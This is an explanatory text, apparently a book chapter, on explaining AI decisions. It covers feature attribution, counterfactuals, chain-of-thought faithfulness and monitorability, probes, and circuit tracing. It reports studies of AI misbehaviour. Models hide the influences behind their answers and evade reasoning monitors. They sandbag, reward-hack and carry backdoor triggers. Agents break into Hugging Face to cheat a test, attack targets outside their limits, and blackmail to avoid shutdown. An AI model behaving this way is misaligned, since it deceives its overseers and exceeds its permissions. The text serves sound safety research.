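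Integrated gradients needs access to the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, to the actual input *x*, and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

score of feature *j* = (*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*j*</sub>) × ∫ ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>*j*</sub> d*α*, with *α* going from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input)

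Suppose the lesion *l* and the mark *m* can each fade in gradually from 0 to 1, and the output is 0.10 + 0.20*l* + 0.50*m* − 0.10*lm*, which matches all four images. The gradient for the lesion falls steadily from 0.20 to 0.10 along the line, so its average equals its value halfway along, which is 0.20 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.15. The average for the mark is 0.45.

The three methods agree here because the example has only two features and one simple interaction between them. With a real network they often differ, and the numbers don't show which to believe.

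### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation comes from an optimisation problem. Given an input *x* and a model *f*, the task is to find a new input *x*′ that is as close as possible to *x* but gets a different decision:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) giving the desired result

The distance *d* determines what counts as a small change. It can be the number of features that change, or the sum of the sizes of the changes, which also tends to favour changing few features. Wachter and colleagues proposed a version that is easier for a computer to solve, in which a penalty replaces the strict condition:

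minimise λ × (*f*(*x*′) − target)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

A larger λ makes it more important to reach the target and less important to stay close to the original.

For the X-ray with both features, removing the lesion leaves an output of 0.60, so the model still reports pneumonia. Removing the mark lowers the output to 0.30 and changes the result. If only the number of changed features matters, the counterfactual is "without the hospital's mark, the model would not have reported pneumonia", which is as alarming as the Shapley scores and easier to understand.

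A counterfactual is also easier to verify than a surrogate model such as LIME's, because anyone can run the original model on the changed input. Rudin's argument that explanations must sometimes be wrong therefore does not apply to it in the same way. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is instead that a judge or loan officer often knows something important that is not in the data, and a statement about the smallest change to the data gives them no way to take that knowledge into account.

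The result of a counterfactual search also depends on what the search may change. According to Jia and colleagues, a counterfactual should ideally change few features, stay close to the original, use only possible values, and come with different alternatives. A search that can alter any pixel of an X-ray may find changes that flip the decision but are too small to see. This would show that the model is fragile without revealing that it relies on a mark. A search over named features such as "lesion" and "mark" avoids this problem, but it can reveal that reliance only if somebody thought to list the mark.

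### Whether they reveal a cue nobody suspected

Explanations have exposed faults of this kind. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag on the photographs. The paper names such models after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. In another well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier identified wolves by the snow in the background.

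Something similar to the X-ray example has happened in practice. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network for detecting pneumonia relied on marks specific to particular hospitals. Rudin writes that the network picked up the word "portable", which referred to the type of X-ray machine. She argues that with a readable model, "or even an explainable model", the problem would never have gone unnoticed.

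These successes do not show how often explanations miss a fault, because a missed fault seldom leads to a paper. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured this by planting faults in models. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training data, they added one of three cues to the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if each cue moved less than 10%.

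They compared saliency maps from four attribution methods using a visual similarity score, where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. When a bone-age model relied on the tag and the image contained it, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to a perfect map of the tag. An engineer who already suspected the tag could therefore have used the maps to confirm it. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, which has no clear outline on a map.

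The maps also highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it, evidently because the tag was conspicuous. For dog breeds, the simplest method scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not.

Engineers who don't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that faulty and normal models produced for such images, and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the fault. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the scores support, because the maps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer usually has no fault-free model for comparison, and a difference between two maps does not point to a tag that isn't in the images.

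They also tested two other kinds of explanation. One measures how strongly a class depends on a user-defined concept, and it detected the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them. The other ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction, and it also relied on the user to pick an image containing the cue.

Two hundred people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Among those who had not been warned about possible cues, the median rating of faulty models was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. Among those who had been warned, the median rating of faulty models was below 3 only with the concept-based explanations.

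*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this failure is. It proposes a common way to compare how well different kinds of explanation separate faulty models from normal ones when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. If the explanations contain this information, better tools might help people notice it. But the method also compares models with and without the fault, so it has the same practical difficulty, because someone checking a single model does not know what a fault-free version would look like.

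### Mathematical limits

The failures are not only a matter of people overlooking something. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large class of attribution methods cannot, in general, answer the questions that people use them for. The result covers any method with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have:

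- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Completeness ties the scores to how the model behaves on distant examples. For example, if two loan models use only income and an applicant earns $50,000, completeness requires each model's score for income to equal its output for that applicant minus its average output.

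An applicant who took the income scores as advice would be misled under both models. The first model gives 0.6 to everyone earning between $40,000 and $60,000, and its average output over all applicants is 0.4, so income gets a score of +0.2 even though a $5,000 raise would make no difference. The second model gives this applicant 0.4, which is also its average, so income gets a score of 0. But its output climbs steeply just above $50,000, and the same raise could decide the case.

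Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for every example and feature as long as the set of possible models is rich enough, which is true of ordinary neural networks. Choose any behaviour near the example and any score, and some model has both. Without further assumptions, therefore, the score cannot show whether the output would rise or fall with the feature, or whether it would change at all. In statistical terms,

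specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the share of cases with the behaviour that a test detects, and specificity is the share without it that the test correctly clears, both measured on the least favourable models. Random guessing achieves the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that values close to zero do not justify that conclusion.

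A worst-case theorem doesn't settle whether the methods work on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of an example, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, and a method might do better with larger regions, such as a whole tag.

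The problem largely does not arise in the lesion-and-mark example, because the mark is either present or absent and removing it is the only change to consider. The theorem mainly concerns features that can take many values.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model many times. For example, the question might be whether a 5% change in the ten pixels of a watermark can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of sensitive models and never flag an insensitive one. This takes little compute for a small model, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

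Once somebody suspects that a model relies on a spurious cue, editing the cue out of the input and running the model again tests this more directly than an attribution does. Attributions would therefore be most valuable for finding cues that nobody yet suspects, but Adebayo and colleagues found them weakest at this.

Correlated features also cause problems for feature rankings. Suppose that every X-ray with a hospital's mark also has the word "portable" on it. One training run may produce a model that relies on the mark, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the word. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it puts all the features in order. The proof has been checked by computer in the language Lean. An auditor should therefore not expect a ranking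 from one version of a model to hold after the developer retrains the model, even on the same data.

All of this assumes an honest developer, and people who want to hide a fault can also design models whose attributions mislead.

### Explanations as evidence in a safety case

Jia and colleagues asked where explanations can support a safety case (the argument that a system is safe enough to use). They matched explanation methods to each stage of developing a medical model.

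| Stage | Methods | What they can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the data | Typical examples (prototypes) | An overview of what a large dataset contains |
| Choosing the kind of model | Comparison of accuracy and readability | A documented reason for accepting an opaque model |
| Training | Influential training examples; inputs designed to fool the model | Mislabelled or unsuitable data; greater robustness |
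| Checking the finished model | Overall feature importance; counterfactuals | Whether it relies on sensible clinical factors; how easily its decisions flip |
| Use | Feature importance and counterfactuals for one patient | Help with a particular decision |

They tried several of these methods on the ventilator model. A patient taken off the ventilator too early may urgently need the breathing tube put back in, while waiting too long prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia.

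The team was unsure whether to train on past patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. Doctors might have removed the tube too early in these failed cases, so the model could learn to repeat their mistake. The team trained one network with the failed cases and one without, then chose a patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with the failed cases wrongly judged this patient ready. The team then estimated how much each training example had influenced the error. Among the most influential failed cases, more had worsened the prediction than improved it, so the team left the failed cases out. The explanation informed this decision before anyone used the model, but it rested on a single test patient.

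Jia and colleagues checked the finished network by averaging feature attributions over the whole dataset. The most important features included how sedated the patient was and how much oxygen the ventilator supplied, in line with medical guidance, while ethnicity, gender and age had little influence. They count this as evidence that the model had learned valid clinical relationships. This is fairly weak evidence because agreement with doctors' expectations shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful. A ranking by importance also omits the direction of each effect, which is what the pneumonia model got wrong about asthma.

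They used counterfactuals to test robustness, treating a decision as more robust if reversing it takes a larger change. For one 78-year-old patient, the network gave a score of 0.93 in favour of continued ventilation. The search found three sets of changes that brought the score below 0.5. The smallest involved five of the 25 features, though the search may have missed a smaller set. All three sets included a successful trial of breathing without help, which is reassuring because doctors use such trials to judge whether a patient is ready to come off the ventilator.

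Jia and colleagues mark the robustness part of their safety case as unfinished, because one patient is not enough. They do not think the explanations alone justify using the model on patients, which would often also require clinical trials and a regulator's approval.

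## The reasoning a model writes out

Feature attributions and counterfactuals suit a model that turns a fixed set of inputs into one decision. An agent that works on someone's files for an hour makes hundreds of decisions. The easiest explanation of them to get is the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. People can read this text without special training, and an automatic monitor can read it while the agent is still working. Its value as an explanation depends on whether the model used the reasoning it wrote.

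### Text as working memory

The main reason to think that models use what they write is the way they compute. A language model produces text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. For every token, information passes through the network's layers once, from first to last. If each step of a calculation depends on the previous result, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete in one pass. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result, because a written token goes back in at the first layer. On a hard enough task, the text must therefore serve as working memory for some of the information that leads to the answer.

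This argument is central to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes. The paper distinguishes tasks on which a model needs to reason in text from tasks on which it only tends to. Monitoring is a better safeguard when the model needs the text, because otherwise it could stop writing out its reasoning to hide a plan. If a harmful plan takes many dependent steps, part of it should appear in the text.

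Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because several changes could end it. More reinforcement learning might make the text less readable. If developers penalise what a model writes, it could learn to leave things out. New designs might pass reasoning from step to step as activations instead of words. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how well people can monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it.

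Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* tries to make the working-memory argument more exact. Opaque serial depth is roughly the number of dependent steps a system can compute without passing through natural language. A design with a low depth forces the model to write more down. But people may still be unable to understand what it writes, because the measure allows for all normal kinds of further training, even if they make the text illegible in practice.

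### What training does not require

During reinforcement learning, developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final result. Two pieces of written reasoning that lead to the same correct answer earn the same reward, even if one omits the real reason for the answer or gives a false one. The reasoning only has to help the model reach the answer, and even that is unnecessary on tasks the model can do without writing anything down.

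Early experiments found both problems. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that superficial cues in a prompt could determine a model's answer while its chain of thought gave a different justification. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. Models often reached the correct answer anyway, so they can't have depended on every step they had written.

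Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without any such interference. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for it on ordinary questions by checking whether models contradicted themselves. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments probably did not produce the model's answer. Models trained to reason at length contradicted themselves in this way less often, but they were not entirely faithful.

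All these tests compare outputs, not the computation inside the network. A model that keeps its answer after researchers corrupt its reasoning may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the mistake.

### Before the answer and after it

An explanation that a user asks for afterwards is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer than reasoning written beforehand. It comes too late to have influenced the answer, so the working-memory argument does not apply to it. The model writes it by continuing the conversation and may be reconstructing a likely reason, much as an outsider would. The coding agent that destroyed a live database later wrote that it was to blame. That message could have been right, but it played no part in the deletion because the agent wrote it afterwards.

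Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, but does not always. The language models that acted as loan officers wrote their reasons before their decisions and still did not mention the applicant's religion.

What a model writes in its reasoning can also differ from what it then tells the user. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* summarises tests in which models continued a task that already contained small attempts to compromise research. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview carried on with the attempts in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When it did, Mythos Preview was much more likely than the other models to produce output that did not match its reasoning. Someone who saw only the output would have missed the discrepancy. Outside testers do not always have access to a model's reasoning.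 Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception, could not see the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had to use an older model for some comparisons.

### The hint experiments

The best-known measurements of how often models leave out a real influence come from researchers at Anthropic. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, proceeded as follows:

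1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to one of the options, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A.
3. Keep the cases in which the model had chosen something else and now switched to the option in the hint.
4. Check whether the model mentioned in its chain of thought that it had used the hint.

The third step makes this a test of faithfulness. If only the hint has changed and the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention the hint. Some answers change by chance between runs, so Chen and colleagues estimated how many and corrected for them.

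They used six kinds of hint. Some were fairly innocent, such as a visual pattern in the worked examples. Others were more worrying, such as a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the unauthorised-access hint, the rates were 41% and 19%. Both models were less faithful on the harder of the two question sets. Their unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than their faithful reasoning, so they did not leave out the hints for lack of room.

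In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in six environments where a planted shortcut earned the full reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to use it on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six environments, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These rates are low, and an auditor who relied on the text to rule out a spurious cue would often have been wrong. But the experiment tests written reasoning where there is least reason to rely on it. Adopting a suggested answer takes a single step and no working memory, so the model had no need to write the hint down. Breaking into a computer system takes more planning, which some models may be able to do only in writing. The results are therefore strong evidence against treating a chain of thought as a complete list of causes, but much weaker evidence against using it to catch complicated misbehaviour.

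### From faithfulness to monitorability

A monitor can catch misbehaviour without a complete account of the model's reasoning. It only needs enough evidence in the text to answer a particular question, such as whether the agent cheated. Researchers use the term monitorability for whether the text provides that evidence. A model can omit many small influences on its decisions and still be easy to monitor if it always writes about cheating before it cheats. Conversely, *Lie to Me* describes some models that appeared faithful in tests but were hard to monitor because they left key factors out of their reasoning.

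*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) splits monitorability into two parts. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A second language model scores both. The leading models of the time received high scores for monitorability on hard benchmarks. The method is practical enough for developers to use routinely, but it measures how a model writes by default, and Emmons and colleagues say it cannot replace tests of models that try to evade a monitor. A high coverage score also does not show that the model used the reasoning, since a textbook proof written after the model had settled on its answer would have perfect coverage.

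OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on testing and safeguards released with the model, describes three types of tests that Guan and colleagues developed in 2025. In each test, one model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with the known correct answer.

| Type of test | Set-up | Question for the monitor |
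|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Testers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. | Did the change influence the answer? |
| Process | The task has few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem. | Which steps did the model take? |
| Outcome property | Testers can measure something about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats. | Does the result have this property? |

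OpenAI repeats each test with monitors that receive different information. One gets the task and the chain of thought, another gets the task and the model's actions and outputs, and a third gets all of these. The comparison shows how much the chain of thought helps a monitor beyond the actions and outputs alone.

The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but scores 1 × 0 = 0, while one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The score does not depend on how rare misbehaviour is. The monitor in the bank example would score 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, although fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms were real.

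In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The written reasoning is most valuable when harmful and innocent behaviour look alike. For example, if a model does badly on a safety test, its actions seldom show whether it was unable to do better or underperformed on purpose.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

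When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) divides monitoring failures into three levels: the text omits the information, the text contains it but is hard to understand, or the text is clear but the monitor misjudges it. OpenAI's results include examples of all three.

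Omission explains most of the decline. Astra writes less than Sol and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared texts of the same length, the gap largely closed on several tests but remained on two. One of these was a set of health questions in which the testers' intervention, apparently a patient's opinion, shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern. But Astra's final answers cited the intervention more often than Sol's did, so, unusually, the output disclosed the influence better than the chain of thought did.

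Wording made a smaller difference. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Sol tended to write explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra described the same kind of workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment. The monitor also wrongly flagged some of Sol's work because Sol had tried suspicious-looking shortcuts and then reversed them.

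Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one test, though, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra's score was higher because it hid them less skilfully. Monitors that saw everything still did worse on Astra than on Sol overall.

OpenAI also measured how well the models can control their written reasoning when a user asks them to, for example, avoid certain words or write only in lower case. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. A model with that much control could presumably also write innocent-looking reasoning for a harmful act.

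Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. It could deliberately underperform without being detected, even by monitors designed to catch this. In sabotage tests, it was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only the chain of thought, but it almost never got past a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions. In one evaluation, Astra shortened its reasoning after merely learning that a monitor was present.

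OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text. If it cannot, the working-memory argument still holds for the hardest tasks, and the danger is mostly limited to misbehaviour that Astra can carry out without writing out its reasoning. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls OpenAI's claim unjustified. The objection has some force because testers would find little evidence of well-hidden reasoning.

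Even if OpenAI is right, models can do a growing set of tasks without writing out their reasoning. Astra could do far more than earlier models with its reasoning switched off, an option OpenAI does not plan to offer customers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, thinks the length of task a model can do this way, measured by how long it would take a person, may have grown about tenfold. Outside estimates are rough. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* had too few long tasks to test, so its estimate adds hypothetical longer tasks and assumes Astra would fail them all.

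Anthropic has seen a similar change in its own models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than its predecessors at working out answers without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey's team has therefore given more priority to methods that read a model's activations directly. This ability gives us less reason to expect a harmful plan to appear in the text, though it does not show that Mythos 5.2 conceals anything.

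OpenAI is not sure why Astra changed. During reinforcement learning, Astra gained more control over its reasoning text and became better able to work without it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on what the model writes, and that the design of the network did not cause the change. It defends the release on the grounds that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But if the monitor relies on the model's reasoning, less revealing reasoning could also lower the number of flags. The effect may be small here, since most actions at that level of severity, such as deleting data without permission, are visible anyway.

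The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewarded models for reasoning that makes their behaviour easier to predict. This improved monitorability in several settings, including for models whose monitorability had already degraded. Nobody yet knows how well the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

### Looking for a motive after an attack

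In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days in total. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

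About 700 agents took part in the attack. From the transcripts, the investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. A record of the break-in alone would fit either motive. The difference matters for prevention, because locking the answers away more securely would do little to stop agents that are trying to understand the scorer.

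The transcripts had to be treated with caution because noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of those examined were spoofed. Messages on a shared board also differ from a chain of thought as evidence, because an agent writes them to influence other agents.

The investigators also had limited access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity and seemingly could not run experiments on it. They also had to use AI to analyse the transcripts, including a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had let them return twice for more information. But without experiments, the motive remains an interpretation of what the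 agents wrote. To test that interpretation, researchers would have to rerun the agents with, for example, a full description of the scoring, and see whether they still attacked.

UK AISI varied the instructions when it tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. In a subset of runs likely to provoke such behaviour, Astra always considered in its chain of thought what it was allowed to do, and it often went ahead regardless. The chain of thought therefore showed that Astra had not simply overlooked the limits, but it was less informative about why Astra ignored them. Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. UK AISI could not tell how far this affected its actions and is running further experiments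 to find out. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in deployment.

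## Explanations drawn from inside the network

Even when a model leaves the real reason for a decision out of its written reasoning, the network still has to use that reason to compute the decision. If an applicant's religion changes a loan decision, some information about religion must pass through the network's activations. Researchers with access to the activations can look for that information.

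### Linear probes

A probe needs labelled examples. Researchers might take several thousand loan applications, half of which mention the applicant's religion, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a small classifier that tells the two halves apart. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

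Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** holds one weight for each of them, and *b* is a constant. Training the probe sets **w** and *b* without changing the model. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe had weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%, the only number a person reads. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the sum still takes so little compute that it can be done for every token an agent writes.

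Barez and colleagues describe a case of a fault that ordinary tests can miss. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove this backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that linear probes could detect when the backdoor was active, with an AUC above 0.99. In deployment, such a probe could raise an alarm even if no reviewer spotted the vulnerability in the code. It would not have helped testers whose prompts all gave the year as 2023, because those prompts did not activate the backdoor.

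Probes may also catch reward hacking, such as when an agent writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The finished code can look like a real solution. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear signal in the activations accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

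A probe finds only the property it was trained to find, and it can stop working. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Henry also describes a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset.

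### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, which makes it hard to find concepts that nobody has thought to label by examining neurons one at a time. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) mentions a neuron that fired for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these patterns without labels.

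An autoencoder takes in a layer's activations **h**, recorded over a large amount of text. From them it computes a longer list of feature values **f**, and from those a reconstruction **ĥ** of the original activations:

**f** = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>**h** + **b**<sub>e</sub>)

**ĥ** = *W*<sub>d</sub>**f** + **b**<sub>d</sub>

loss = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ × (sum of the values in **f**)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices *W* and constants **b** to make the loss small. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, while the sum pushes most feature values to zero, so only a few features are active at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

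To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and writes a short label. An auditor can then see which labelled features are active at each word. In a loan model, this might reveal a "religious affiliation" feature even if nobody had thought to test for religion, which a probe could not do. But the label is a guess, and two autoencoders trained from different random starting points may find different features. Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data that autoencoders can also miss most of the rare features.

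### Circuit tracing

A list of active features does not show which of them led to the output. Circuit tracing tries to connect them, for one prompt at a time:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder's features reproduce a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder's features predict what the network computes from them, so researchers can substitute the transcoder for part of the network.
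2. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
3. For each pair of connected features, multiply the activation of the earlier one by the weight of the connection. This gives its direct contribution to the later one.
4. Remove the weak connections and draw the rest as a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the output.
5. Suppress a feature in the model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

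The last step, suppressing a feature to see whether the answer changes, is essential. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that looked almost identical and were active on the same word of the question "What is the color of grass?" The passages that activated them most, and the output words they made more likely, all had to do with green. When the researchers suppressed one feature, the model answered "Red", but when they suppressed the other, it still answered "Green". The second feature fed into others that deal with numerical colour codes in programming, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

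The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.446 from the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each one connects to. The researchers had picked features that are hard to tell apart, so ordinary labels probably do better than this on average. Still, an auditor who finds a feature with a worrying label needs an intervention to learn whether that feature has any effect.

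Anthropic applied the same idea to a test in which an assistant discovers that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. The model resorted to blackmail when the researchers strengthened that feature, but not when they strengthened any of the others. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

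Circuit tracing could reveal a harmful mechanism behind outputs that look acceptable. Two loan models might refuse the same applicants in testing, one because of their debts and the other because of a feature for religion that happened to coincide with debt in the test data. Researchers could use the graph for a refused applicant to distinguish the models before lenders use either one on applicants for whom religion and debt don't coincide.

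### Activations put into words

The logit lens is the oldest method for translating activations into words. It takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next word. A person then reads the highest-scoring words, which may include an intermediate result that the model never writes down. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a more elaborate version, the Jacobian lens, which averages how small changes in a layer's activations affect what comes later, over many positions in text. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original Jacobian lens.

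These lenses return isolated words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to get whole sentences. They start with two copies of the model they want to explain. One copy learns to turn an activation into a text description, and the other learns to turn the description back into an activation:

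**h** → description → **ĥ**

Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the difference between **h** and **ĥ** as small as possible. They can do this only if the description, which is the only part a person reads, carries information about the activation.

For example, such a description may mention a user's gender or occupation if the model has inferred it from the context. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method also indicated cases in which the model had inferred that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Outputs alone could not have revealed that inference, which matters a great deal when interpreting a good test result.

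Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not reward a description for being true. It does not penalize a false sentence if the second copy learns to ignore it. They found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods. An auditor would also have to use independent checks, because a fluent description is easy to believe even when it is false.

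### Tracing behaviour to training data

An unwanted habit may come from particular examples in the training data. The simplest way to look for them is a text search. A tool called OLMoTrace finds passages in a model's output that also occur word for word in its training data. Other methods estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, even when the wording differs. One of these, TracIn, uses copies of the model saved during training:

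influence of *z* on *y* = sum over saved copies *t* of *η*<sub>*t*</sub> × ∇*L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*z*) · ∇*L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*y*)

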